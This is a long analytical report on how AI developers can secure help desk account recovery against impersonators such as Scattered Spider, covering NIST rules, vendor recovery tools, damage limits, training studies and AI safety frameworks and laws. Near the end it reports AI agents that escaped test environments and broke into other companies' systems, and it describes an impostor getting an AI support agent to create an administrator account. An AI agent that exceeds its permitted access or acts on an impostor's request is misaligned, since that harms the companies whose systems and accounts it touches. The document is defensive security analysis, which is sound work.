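| IAL1 | Online or on site, with or without an agent | One piece, which can be as weak as a phone account | Mass automated fraud and misuse of stolen personal data |
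| IAL2 | Online or on site, with or without an agent | Two pieces, at least one of them strong, or a single piece of the highest grade | Targeted attacks, simple forgeries, stolen documents and social engineering |
| IAL3 | On site, with an agent in the room or watching through a kiosk the company controls | The same as IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the company keeps | Advanced forgeries and more skilled social engineering |

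A passport with a chip can count as evidence of the highest grade, but only if the service checks the issuing government's digital signature on the chip. A photograph of the passport's picture page doesn't qualify, because a forger can print a convincing page but can't produce the government's signature.

NIST sets three assurance levels for logins. AAL1 accepts a single proof, AAL2 requires two, and AAL3 requires a phishing-resistant authenticator whose secret nobody can copy off the device. NIST recognizes four ways to recover an account: a saved code, a code sent to an address on file, a code sent to a recovery contact, and repeated identity proofing. An organization may add its own method, such as the ordinary reset through a conversation with a help desk agent, but only after a documented risk analysis.

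To recover an AAL2 account, a person must do one of three things:

- supply two codes obtained by different methods;
- supply one code and log in with one authenticator that still works;
- go through identity proofing again.

The same options apply to an AAL3 account if the company originally checked its owner at IAL1 or IAL2. A password counts as an authenticator, so a password and a texted code would be enough to recover an account that normally requires a hardware key. By the weakest-way-in rule, the account would then be about as secure as that combination. An AI developer that fully met NIST's recovery rules could still lose a researcher's account to a phished password and a SIM swap.

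NIST closes the gap only for people whose identity was checked at Identity Assurance Level 3 (IAL3). They must pass a biometric comparison with the sample taken when they first appeared on site. A developer could do the same for the few employees who can access model weights, since most of them visit an office at some point.

A company that never checked a remote employee's documents can't verify a caller by repeating identity proofing, because it has nothing to compare the caller with. If a company did check and kept a good copy of the documents or a biometric sample, NIST allows it to skip all but the final step, matching the person to that record.

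Notices to the employee are the last safeguard. NIST requires at least two notification addresses for each account and a message to every address that isn't postal. Recovering an AAL3 account also triggers a letter. The letter arrives too late to stop a theft that takes hours, but an intruder who controls the employee's email can't delete it.

### Designing the call away

Every check made during a call has some weakness, so NIST, Okta and Microsoft all advise employers to make such calls rare. The overlap is useful because Okta and Microsoft sell the products they recommend and NIST doesn't.

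The basic step is to give each person at least two phishing-resistant authenticators on separate devices. Okta suggests enrolling both the work laptop and the phone, which costs nothing extra with Okta's own app, or adding a security key. Passkeys that sync through Apple's or Google's cloud also survive the loss of a phone. *Synced passkeys and high assurance account recovery* (Patel, 2025) announced support for them in Microsoft Entra. Synced passkeys move some of the risk to the employee's personal Apple or Google account, whose recovery process the employer doesn't control. NIST does not accept them at AAL3, its highest authentication assurance level, because their secrets can leave the device.

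The company should require a strong login before anyone adds a device. NIST requires the person to log in at the assurance level where the new device will be used, or at the highest level the account supports if that is lower. Someone who has phished a password and a code can therefore add another code app but not a hardware key. This protects the company only if its sensitive applications don't accept codes from these apps.

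Okta's strongest setting goes further and requires a phishing-resistant login before any change to an authenticator. New employees have no authenticator yet, so the company registers security keys to their accounts in advance and hands the keys over. For companies that aren't ready for this, Okta suggests a list of rules that the system applies in order:

1. Employees with enough strong authenticators may change a device only from a company computer and with a phishing-resistant login.
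2. Others must pass an ID check, or may use weaker methods from a trusted network during their first few days.
3. The system refuses everyone else.

An impostor would try to exploit the middle rule by claiming to be a new employee, so Okta advises moving employees out of it as quickly as possible.

For the few who still get locked out, Winterford (2025), who heads Okta's threat research, recommends in *Account Recovery, without Password Resets* a temporary access code issued after the ID check. Winterford points out that someone can intercept a temporary password and use it before the employee does. A company can restrict an access code more tightly, making it valid for only a few minutes, from certain places or on a registered device, or only together with another authenticator already on the account. Frontline agents then no longer need the power to reset passwords or MFA.

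A code that works only on a registered device is useless to an employee who has lost their only one. The company has to relax that condition for the people most likely to call, and an impostor will claim to be one of them. The ID check that comes before the code therefore matters more than the limits on the code.

Microsoft's automated account recovery sends a locked-out employee to an outside company, which checks their identity document and face and issues a digital credential. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, compares the name in that credential with the employee's record and, if they match, gives the employee a Temporary Access Pass to enroll a new passkey. By default it compares only the first and last name, which Microsoft warns may not be enough for high-risk accounts. It suggests also connecting the check to staff records or the badge system. For some accounts, such as a chief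 executive's, Microsoft suggests that a company might allow recovery only in person or with a human involved. The accounts of researchers who can access model weights belong in that group too.

### A researcher abroad without laptop or key

Suppose a thief steals a researcher's bag at a conference abroad, with her work laptop and only security key inside. She still has her passport and her phone, but the phone has no work login on it.

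| Procedure | What happens | Time to regain a login | What an impostor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | She calls, gives her birth date and employee number, and gets a temporary password; the agent removes her old key | 10 minutes | Two facts about her |
| Middling | The agent calls her number on file, then compares her face with her passport on a video call and issues a one-hour pass | 30 to 60 minutes | Control of her phone number, and either a forged passport or live false video of her |
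| Strong | Her phone reads the passport's chip, software compares her live face with the chip's photo and her badge photo, and she gets a code valid for a few minutes | 20 to 30 minutes | A genuine chip in her name, and live false video that passes the liveness and tampering checks |

The times are guesses that assume the help desk answers immediately. At night, the medium-strength procedure might take until morning because it needs a trained agent, while software can run the strong one at any hour.

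Under the weak procedure, the impostor doesn't need to forge anything or clone her voice. He may even learn from the conference program when she will be away with a believable reason to call.

The middling procedure would have stopped the callers who only answered questions, but criminals know how to defeat parts of it. Several people linked to Scattered Spider started out in SIM swapping, and a forged passport only has to look right through a webcam. If the agent also compared the caller's face with the badge photo, a forged passport showing the impostor's face would no longer be enough.

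Under the strong procedure, if she had packed her real passport in the bag, the thief would have its chip, but he would not have her face. A determined attacker with good fake video might still succeed, which is a reason to withhold the most sensitive access until she comes to an office in person.

She regains her login about as fast under the strong procedure as under the middling one, because the company took her badge photo and set up the software beforehand. The longer delay comes from replacing her laptop. If the company's applications accept only its own devices, she will wait a day or more for a replacement, whichever way she proves her identity. If the company doesn't check devices, she can work at once on a borrowed computer under the weak procedure, but so can an impostor.

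With a passkey on her phone, she would not have needed to call the help desk. She could have logged in with it and enrolled a new key when one arrived. An impostor would have had to steal the phone and unlock it.

### Lockouts, privacy and dependence on vendors

Strict checks keep out some genuine employees. At NIST's minimum accuracy, a service could wrongly reject 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine faces, so the share of honest employees who fail on the first try could reach

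$$1-(0.90\times0.99)\approx 11\%.$$

Microsoft estimates that 1% to 3% of users need account recovery each month. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would have 50 to 150 cases a month, and up to about 16 of those people might fail the first check. Good services should fail fewer people, and many will pass on a second attempt.

The strength of the system depends on how it handles people who fail the ID check. In Microsoft's system, an employee whose name doesn't match goes back to the company's normal help desk process. Samsara's staff instructions also send failed checks to a human contact. If that contact still accepts a birth date as proof, an impostor can avoid the ID check by failing it. At the University of Michigan, failed ID checks can also end self-service recovery and send the person to support staff, according to the university's *You've Reached the Limit for Temporary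 Access Codes Error*. This limit on repeated attempts is sensible if support staff ask for proof at least as strong as the ID check.

Human checks are practical for a company with 150 employees. If every employee needed a 20-minute video call each month, the calls would take 50 hours, less than a third of one agent's working time. The delay is more noticeable to the person waiting, especially an engineer who is locked out while a system is failing. A company can prepare for this by giving on-call staff a third key instead of a faster reset.

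Security staff can easily underrate the privacy problem with face scans. NIST requires explicit consent and a published policy on how long the organization keeps biometric data and how it deletes them. Consent means less when refusing could keep someone from working. According to Patel, the face check built into Microsoft's system shares only the result of the match. But the outside company that examines the ID has its own policy on what it keeps, and a collection of passport scans is an attractive target. Employees who object should have an alternative that requires no face scan, such as a second key or a visit to an office.

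Some genuine employees can't easily pass a document and selfie check. An employee's passport may be at a consulate for a visa, her name may have changed, or a disability may make the selfie difficult. Face software may also work less well for some groups, and NIST allows error rates for any one group to be up to 25% worse than the overall rate. For such cases it recommends trusted referees, who are trained to weigh unusual evidence and must record their reasons. An impostor would try to exploit the same discretion that helps genuine employees. NIST wants referees to watch for distress and confusion as signs of social engineering, but an employee whose bag has just been stolen abroad is likely to show both.

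Companies that buy these checks also depend on the seller. Microsoft accepts only ID-checking companies approved and listed in its own store, and customers can't bring their own. Patel named three at launch, covering documents from 192 countries. If the provider has an outage, nobody can recover an account that way. If its document check misses a new kind of forgery, every customer has the same weakness until the provider fixes it.

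The evidence that the products save money is weak. Patel quotes one customer, the security company Inspark, as saying its service desk costs for recovery fell by 72%, but doesn't explain how Inspark measured this. The University of Michigan also uses ID checks, but according to its *Self Service Recovery Codes for Okta Multi Factor*, only students can use self-service recovery, and they must enter their password before the ID check. Nearly everyone else, including almost all staff, has to contact a service desk.

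## How can a company limit the damage of a wrongly granted reset?

An impostor will sometimes pass even a careful identity check, and an agent in a hurry may skip the check, as Cognizant's agents allegedly did at Clorox. A company can limit which accounts agents can reset and what the caller can reach in the hours after a reset, and make sure someone notices the mistake quickly.

### Thirty fraudulent calls

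Suppose, with invented numbers, that a help desk wrongly grants a reset on only 2% of fraudulent calls. If impostors call 30 times in a year, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{30}\approx 0.45.$$

Now add a second check before any reset takes effect, and suppose it wrongly passes 5% of the impostors who got through the first. Each call then succeeds with a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and the chance of at least one success falls to

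$$1-(1-0.001)^{30}\approx 0.03.$$

Halving the first agent's error rate instead would only have lowered the 45% to 26%. A mediocre second check therefore reduces the risk more than a big improvement in the first one, provided the two fail for different reasons. If the second check is a colleague who reads "identity verified" in the ticket and approves half the impostors, the figure is 26% again.

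Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) recommends getting approval from the employee's known manager, through a separate channel, before the help desk agent processes a reset. The engineer Nik Kale objects in SC Media that companies build their urgent recovery procedures to avoid this kind of delay. An impostor will then claim that the request is urgent. A company could close this loophole by naming an approver for every shift, so that real emergencies don't need an exemption from approval.

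### One refused call should warn every agent

The calculation assumes that every call has the same chance of success, but callers learn from earlier attempts. Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) describes how Scattered Spider's members first call posing as an ordinary employee and get a password reset. They then search the company's internal documents for the name of an administrator and call again as that person. Mandiant notes that they are more confident and better informed on the second call.

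A help desk can also learn from attempted attacks if its agents share what they hear. In the example, suppose the whole desk switched to a stricter check that no impostor could pass after the first refused call. The impostors would get one real try, with a 2% chance of success. If the agents recognized the attack only at the third refusal, the chance would be about 6%, still far below 45%, even though no agent had become better at judging callers.

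When an agent refuses a reset request, the help desk should put a warning on the employee's record that every agent can see, and someone should tell the real employee. Otherwise the next agent to get a call, perhaps on another shift or in another country, won't know about the earlier attempt. Because the caller may switch to a different name, the desk also needs to circulate the phone number and the story the caller used. The warning should trigger a stricter check rather than a lockout, because otherwise anyone could lock a researcher out of her account with a failed attempt to impersonate her.

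### Accounts the help desk cannot reset

Mandiant advises companies to forbid phone resets for the accounts that control the staff directory or the virtual servers. If someone does reset one, the company should treat it as a critical incident until it can show that the reset was legitimate.

Denying help desk agents permission to reset certain accounts protects those accounts even when an agent fails to follow a written rule. Winterford (2023) explains in *Go “Secure by Default” With Custom Admin Roles for IT support staff* that Okta customers can limit a support role to certain tasks and users, and can prevent agents from using it on any administrator's account. Diallo adds that if front-line agents issue temporary access codes instead of resetting logins, the company can make the codes unavailable for administrators and other valuable targets.

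An AI developer needs its own list of valuable targets, because Microsoft's built-in limits in Entra protect administrators but not a researcher who can read the model weights and has no administrator role. The list should include such researchers, identity administrators, and anyone in the legal or operations departments who holds emergency access. If the developer caps access to the weights as RAND suggests, the list will be short enough for a small in-house team to handle their resets, in person where possible.

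Diallo also recommends that administrators hold no standing privileges. An administrator would work from an account with few rights and get a stronger role for a limited time after two people authorize it. An impostor who got that administrator's login reset would still need to deceive the people who approve the stronger role.

### Holding back access after a reset

For privileged accounts, Kale proposes a quarantine of 30 to 60 minutes after anyone enrolls a new login device. During that time the account could not gain new privileges, export a mailbox, create cloud keys, read production secrets or download large amounts of data. A second approver could lift the restriction for a genuine request. Kale wants to interrupt the intruder's first moves, and cites a CrowdStrike figure that intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first system they enter.

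Kale's one-hour quarantine is probably too short. Co-op's intruders began to misuse the account about an hour after the reset, so the quarantine might have ended just as they started. An intruder who knows the rule can also wait. The delay helps mainly by giving the real employee time to object, which an hour doesn't do if the employee is asleep. Ending the restriction when someone confirms the request would be safer than ending it when a timer runs out. The Cyber Safety Review Board's suggestion that phone companies wait up to 24 hours is closer to what a researcher's account needs.

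A limit on large downloads protects model weights but not training methods, which can be described on one page. To protect both, an AI developer would also have to withhold old chat history, design documents and code, and give the employee only new mail, her calendar and calls until someone confirms the reset. That is inconvenient, but few people would be affected at any time. The company of 5,000 employees considered earlier would have at most about 150 recoveries a month. If each took up half a working day, the company would lose at most about 75 of its roughly 100,000 working days a month.

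In the intrusions Mandiant links to the ShinyHunters name, attackers authorized a mail add-on and used it to delete the message announcing a new login method. This is a good reason to follow NIST's rule and notify a second address too. Mandiant also suggests that after a video check, the help desk agent email the employee's manager a picture of the person who asked for the reset. The agent has never met the employee, but the manager would notice a stranger's face even if the forged ID card was convincing.

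### Alerts and ending the session

Kale cites figures from Talos, Cisco's threat research group, showing that fraudulent registrations of login devices rose 178% in a year. Attackers targeted registrations handled by administrators three times as often as those handled by users. The figures don't include a base count, so they don't show how common the attacks are.

In the logs, a wrongly granted reset looks like an authorized agent doing their job, so an alert has to combine the reset with other events. The table lists signals that Mandiant recommends watching for, with its suggested thresholds. The innocent explanations in the table are guesses.

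| Signal | Threshold | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Login with a new method from a country new to that user | Any | An employee lost her phone while travelling |
| One internet address changes login devices for several people | Three people in 10 minutes | New staff are setting up in the same office |
| Someone deletes emails about new login methods | Two in 30 minutes | An employee is clearing her inbox |
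| Password reset or new device outside business hours | Any | An employee is working late or abroad |
| Reset with no matching ticket or call record | Any | An agent forgot to open a ticket |

The country signal would miss a caller who connects through a server near the employee's home. The missing-ticket signal would catch a reset made outside the normal process, but not one made by an agent who was fooled and filled in the ticket correctly. No single signal is enough. An alert that waits for the morning shift is also of little use when an intruder takes 29 minutes to spread after getting in.

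An intruder may keep access for a while after an administrator revokes it. After a login, an application holds an access token, which lets it fetch data, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Revoking the refresh token stops the renewal, but the last access token may keep working until it expires. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default, according to its guide to revoking access. In an hour, a connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry 450 gigabytes, more than twice the compressed size of the hypothetical model used earlier to estimate how long a theft would take.

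With continuous access evaluation, Microsoft's services end a session soon after an event such as a revocation, without waiting for the token to expire. Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours under this system, but programs that don't support it keep the ordinary one-hour token, so a company has to know which of its applications are covered. Mandiant advises revoking sessions and application authorizations across the identity provider and the cloud applications connected to it, and pausing all enrollment of new devices during the incident response.

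The people responding to a wrongly granted reset should not discuss it on the company's usual channels. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider's members often search Slack, Teams and email for conversations about their own intrusion, and frequently join the response calls. Okta's help desk role lets an agent end a user's sessions, and a company could tell its agents to do so as soon as they suspect a reset was wrongly granted, without asking anyone first. If they were mistaken, the employee would have to log in again.

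### When another company runs the help desk

A contractor's agents need the same limits, but the client has less control over them. The client can set the contractor's permissions itself, so that outside staff can issue codes for ordinary employees but have no power over the accounts of anyone on the list of valuable targets. It can also write the identity check into the contract, with no exceptions for urgent requests. The contract should require the contractor to hand over call recordings on the day the client asks for them and to report refused calls immediately. A fee that depends on how fast agents close tickets gives the contractor a reason to rush the identity check.

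Liability terms in a help desk contract matter less for an AI developer than for most clients. Clorox may recover some of its losses from Cognizant in court, but compensation would not undo the theft of a developer's model weights.

Mandiant has also seen attackers call help desks posing as support staff from an outside vendor and ask for access. It advises help desks to end the call, contact the company's account manager for that vendor using details already on file, and not act on the request until that person confirms it.

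Test calls can show whether any of this works, but a company needs a lot of them. If a help desk wrongly grants 2% of fraudulent requests, there is about a two-in-three chance that it will refuse all of 20 test calls ($0.98^{20}\approx0.67$), and the company may conclude that the desk is safe. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the company needs about 150 calls, spread over shifts and sites and made in the names of employees who have agreed to it. Testing whether agents share warnings takes far fewer calls. After being refused once, the tester calls again an hour later and sees whether the next agent already knows about the first attempt.

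### Does training help?

The best evidence comes from email. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a 2025 study of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked the link, and the fifth saw only an error message.

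Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Which email they received mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a notice about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. How recently someone had completed the hospital's yearly security course made no significant difference.

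Part of the reason is that employees barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may already have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues found no benefit among those who finished a static page, which suggests that the interactive exercise itself taught people something.

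*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier experiment on about 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months, found that training did harm. Half the employees saw a voluntary training page after clicking on a simulated phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up, found a slight benefit from training, but people who only got emails warning of consequences did just as well. Its interviews with 25 participants suggested that training can leave employees overconfident.

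There appears to be no published controlled trial of training for help desk agents. The email studies are a weak guide because a company can make 30 agents practise refusing a caller, whereas a hospital can't make 19,000 people study a web page, and help desk agents handle reset requests every day. The nearest evidence is the ViKing experiment, in which telling volunteers what not to do cut the share who gave information to an automated caller by more than half. Training agents to apply a rule ("no reset without a callback") is therefore more promising than training them to sense a liar, and the company can check call recordings to see whether they apply it.

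### AI agents that reset logins

Some companies have automated part of this work. ServiceNow, whose platform many large companies use for IT support, sells a chatbot that employees can reach from Slack or Microsoft Teams. Customers can set it up to file tickets or reset passwords, and newer AI agents on the platform can plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

In October 2025 the security firm AppOmni told ServiceNow that outsiders could pose as any user of its AI agents. ServiceNow had given the connections for these agents the same secret at every customer, and the connections accepted an email address as proof of identity, without requiring MFA. In AppOmni's demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator got an AI agent to create a new account with full administrator rights.

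AppOmni judged that the false identity alone would have carried little risk, because an impostor could have messaged human support staff in someone else's name but could not have read the replies. The flaw was serious because the AI agent could act on the message by itself. ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems within a week, and the flaw became public in January 2026, according to *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no sign of exploitation.

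Attackers exploited an AI support tool at Meta to reset the passwords of Instagram users, not Meta staff. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the support chatbot to link an account to a new email address, receives a code there and resets the password. Gizmodo reports that the abuse began on 17 April 2026 and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted 20,225 accounts, but this is an upper limit because the real owners may have reset some of the passwords. A human agent who handled 40 resets a day would need about 500 working days to make that many mistakes, even if every reset were wrong.

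Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, thinks chatbots are as open to persuasion as human agents. But Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the chatbot worked as intended and that, because of a bug, separate code didn't compare the new address with the one on the account. If Meta is right, the attackers didn't need to persuade the chatbot. Either way, the chatbot can pass on a request, but ordinary code that the conversation can't influence should compare the addresses and decide whether the request goes through.

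Accounts with two-factor login resisted the attack because the tool reset only the password. A help desk, human or automated, does less damage when fooled if it can reset only one of the two login factors.

Software doesn't get tired or skip a step to please an impatient caller, but Security Affairs' *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* argues that it can repeat one mistake thousands of times without becoming suspicious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies each receive 30 fraudulent calls a year. If human agents are wrong 2% of the time, about 450 of the companies suffer at least one bad reset each year. If the companies instead all use the same AI agent, which makes no mistakes except that in one year out of ten attackers find a flaw that works everywhere, an average of 100 companies a year suffer a bad reset, with none in most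 years and all 1,000 in a bad one.

For a single company, a 10% risk is better than 45% but worse than the 3% that a human desk reaches with an independent second check. A vendor can also fix a flaw for every customer at once, as ServiceNow did for the systems it hosts, while human agents have to change their habits one by one. For routine lockouts, I expect a well-limited AI agent to do better than a rushed human.

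A company can limit mass abuse by capping how many resets the AI agent may grant in a day. At 150 recoveries a month, or about seven per working day, a cap of 15 would rarely block a legitimate reset and would stop an attack like the one on Instagram almost immediately. A cap wouldn't stop an intruder who needs only one reset to get into a particular researcher's account, so the AI agent should also be unable to reset any account that human agents can't.

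## What do security frameworks and laws ask of AI developers here?

An AI developer can cap how many resets its help desk grants and remove the desk's access to researchers' accounts, but few outside bodies require either measure. Government agencies have published voluntary advice on handling help desk calls. Auditors certify companies against general security standards, which cover replacement logins only loosely. Laws passed since 2024 require the largest AI developers to explain how they protect model weights, but let them choose their own reset procedures.

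### Government advice

Seven agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain signed the July 2025 update of the FBI and CISA advisory on Scattered Spider. The advisory has the fullest official account of how the group gets help desk resets, but its recommendations about them are much less specific. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), one of the seven, puts tested offline backups, phishing-resistant MFA and controls on which software can run at the top of its copy. The longer list includes limits on remote desktop tools, passwords of at least 15 characters and a banner on email from outside, but no item covers how a help desk agent should check a caller's identity.

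The closest recommendation is to train employees against vishing. On resets the advisory only refers readers to the 2025 post by Ellison and Whitehouse.

That post does tell companies to review how their help desks authenticate staff. It ends by referring readers back to the advisory, but neither document describes a check that would be good enough. The National Cyber Security Centre also gave retailers specific guidance directly, so some companies may know more than the public does.

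In the advisory, the agencies recommend that companies test their controls against the techniques it lists from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. One of these techniques is calling help desk staff and persuading them to reset a password or MFA token, so following the recommendation would include having testers call the company's own help desk.

Nobody checks whether a company has followed either document, and a breached company has no duty to answer the FBI's request for details.

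New York's Department of Financial Services has more power over the companies it regulates, such as banks and insurers. In an October 2024 letter, it warned them about AI-generated voices and video and advised them to avoid authentication by text message, voice or video in favor of methods that a deepfake can't imitate, such as security keys. The letter added no new requirements but explained how the department interprets its cybersecurity regulation, which it enforces with examinations and fines. That regulation doesn't cover AI developers as such, so regulators supervise a New York bank's login checks more closely than a frontier AI developer's.

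### What an audit would test

General security standards address the reset more directly. NIST's *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of controls for US government systems, requires an organization to write its own procedures for lost, compromised or damaged authenticators. For moderate- and high-impact systems, it also requires identity proofing and training on social engineering. For high-impact systems, someone must check the identity evidence in person. NIST's separate identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, are much more specific about account recovery.

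ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, includes a control on managing passwords and other login secrets. Its companion guidance, ISO 27002, recommends verifying a user's identity before issuing new, replacement or temporary ones. A certification body usually audits the company every three years, with shorter visits each year. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines the controls the company has described against general criteria for granting access. A Type II report covers how those controls worked over several months.

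OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits among the company's checks, so an outside auditor has probably looked at how OpenAI issues and replaces logins. This provides some assurance, but auditors mostly read the written procedure and sample the records.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a help desk handles 1,800 recoveries a year, that agents skip the identity check in 1% of them, and that the auditor samples 25 tickets. The chance that the sample includes at least one skipped check is

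$$1-(1-0.01)^{25}\approx 0.22.$$

An auditor reviewing help desk tickets can find a skipped identity check only if the ticket records the omission. An agent who skipped the check and wrote "verified" would pass the audit. So would an agent who asked only for a birth date, if the company's procedure requires no more. The audit can show that a company has a procedure and mostly follows it, but not that the procedure would stop an impostor.

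### Which attackers the developers promise to stop

Most leading developers have published a policy on the severe risks of their models that includes some promises about security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the elements the policies share and notes that each policy takes its own approach to risk. One of the main differences on security is which attackers a developer names.

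Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original 2023 policy used if-then commitments, under which Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards, for example against the theft of a model's weights, if the model exceeded a certain capability level. The company designed its ASL-3 security standard, in use since May 2025, to stop criminal groups but not the most sophisticated state operations. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. It has no separate section on staff accounts or account recovery.

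xAI's August 2025 risk management framework made a similar claim, that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended protection in line with SL2 for models with dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

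Scattered Spider is a criminal group without state backing, so Anthropic's and xAI's promises should both cover it. But those promises concern what an intruder can steal, so either company could keep its promise with a weak help desk. An impostor could get a reset every month, and the promise would still hold if output limits and second approvals prevented theft of the weights. The promises are also weaker for algorithmic insights, which an ordinary account can often reach.

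OpenAI doesn't name an attacker class in either of its public frameworks. The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* refers only to external and internal adversaries, but it is more concrete about controls than about attackers. For models with High capability, the level at which they could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, employees must log in with MFA from managed devices. Access to the models must be strictly limited and may need extra approval, and changes to critical infrastructure should go through several people. Outside auditors must regularly validate these controls. The list doesn't include help desks, account recovery or social engineering.

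These controls would still slow down an impostor. The managed-device rule is the same kind of check that stopped ReliaQuest's intruders, but it depends on a help desk agent who can reset a login not being able to register a new device too. The listed controls allow a company to let one agent do both.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would first have to confirm the release, conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly.

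OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for models with Critical capability, one level above High, but it lists specific security controls only for High. This is because OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the document before it did. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, so a criminal group would want its weights.

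OpenAI's latest account of its precautions, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), deals with risks from its own models rather than social engineering. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the paper covers how OpenAI contains its models during research, tests them before staff use them and monitors them after release. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for how fast it can end a session on a stolen employee account. Some of the precautions might also help against intruders, since network barriers that keep a model from sending data out would also obstruct an intruder inside the same research environment.

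OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The stated scope doesn't include how employees recover their accounts.

### What the laws add

The security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed legal text. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. They must also carry out a list of measures, including MFA and a regular review of who can access the weights, or achieve the same objectives another way.

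The chapter mentions social engineering, but the measure it gives is filtering email for suspicious attachments, links and other phishing attempts, which doesn't stop an attacker who phones the help desk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of its EU security plan, follows four of the Code's five headings for security measures. It omits the fifth, general security measures, which includes social engineering. The framework describes its list as non-exhaustive, so this doesn't show that OpenAI lacks such measures. The full plan goes to the European Commission's AI Office and may name the attackers that the summary omits.

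Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, within five days of learning of it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer or modification. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but unauthorized access to the weights or their theft counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that lost its weights to a help desk impostor might therefore have to report the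 theft to the EU within days but have no duty to report it to California under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office that oversees the act is in the Department of Financial Services, which has warned banks about imitated voices and could ask AI developers about the same threat. However, the act sets no standard for help desk resets.

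*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors check a developer against its own published framework, and the framework leaves out account recovery, they will have no reason to look at the help desk.

A state can also sue a developer without relying on a rule about the specific failure. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that Bonta accused the company of making deceptive safety claims. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that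 the complaint calls the attack on the AI company Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

The allegations do not concern staff accounts, and no court has ruled on them. But a developer whose model weights were stolen through its help desk could face the same arguments. Help desk impersonation has been publicly known since at least 2022, so a prosecutor could easily argue that the loss was foreseeable, and could use any published claim that the developer's security would withstand criminals as evidence of deception. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of incidents from his investigators and answered subpoenas partly with blog posts. If that is true, a state may struggle even to learn that a help desk reset went wrong.

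### Detailed goals for weights, few rules for resets

| Document | Resets or social engineering | Nearest requirement | Attackers named | Who checks, and what failure brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and CISA advisory | Describes both in detail | Phishing-resistant MFA and vishing training | Scattered Spider | Nobody; no penalty |
| Ellison and Whitehouse | Resets | Review how the help desk authenticates staff | Criminals in general | Nobody; no penalty |
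| New York financial regulator's letter | Social engineering and deepfakes | Login methods a deepfake can't imitate | Users of AI tools | The regulator, for financial companies; fines under an existing regulation |
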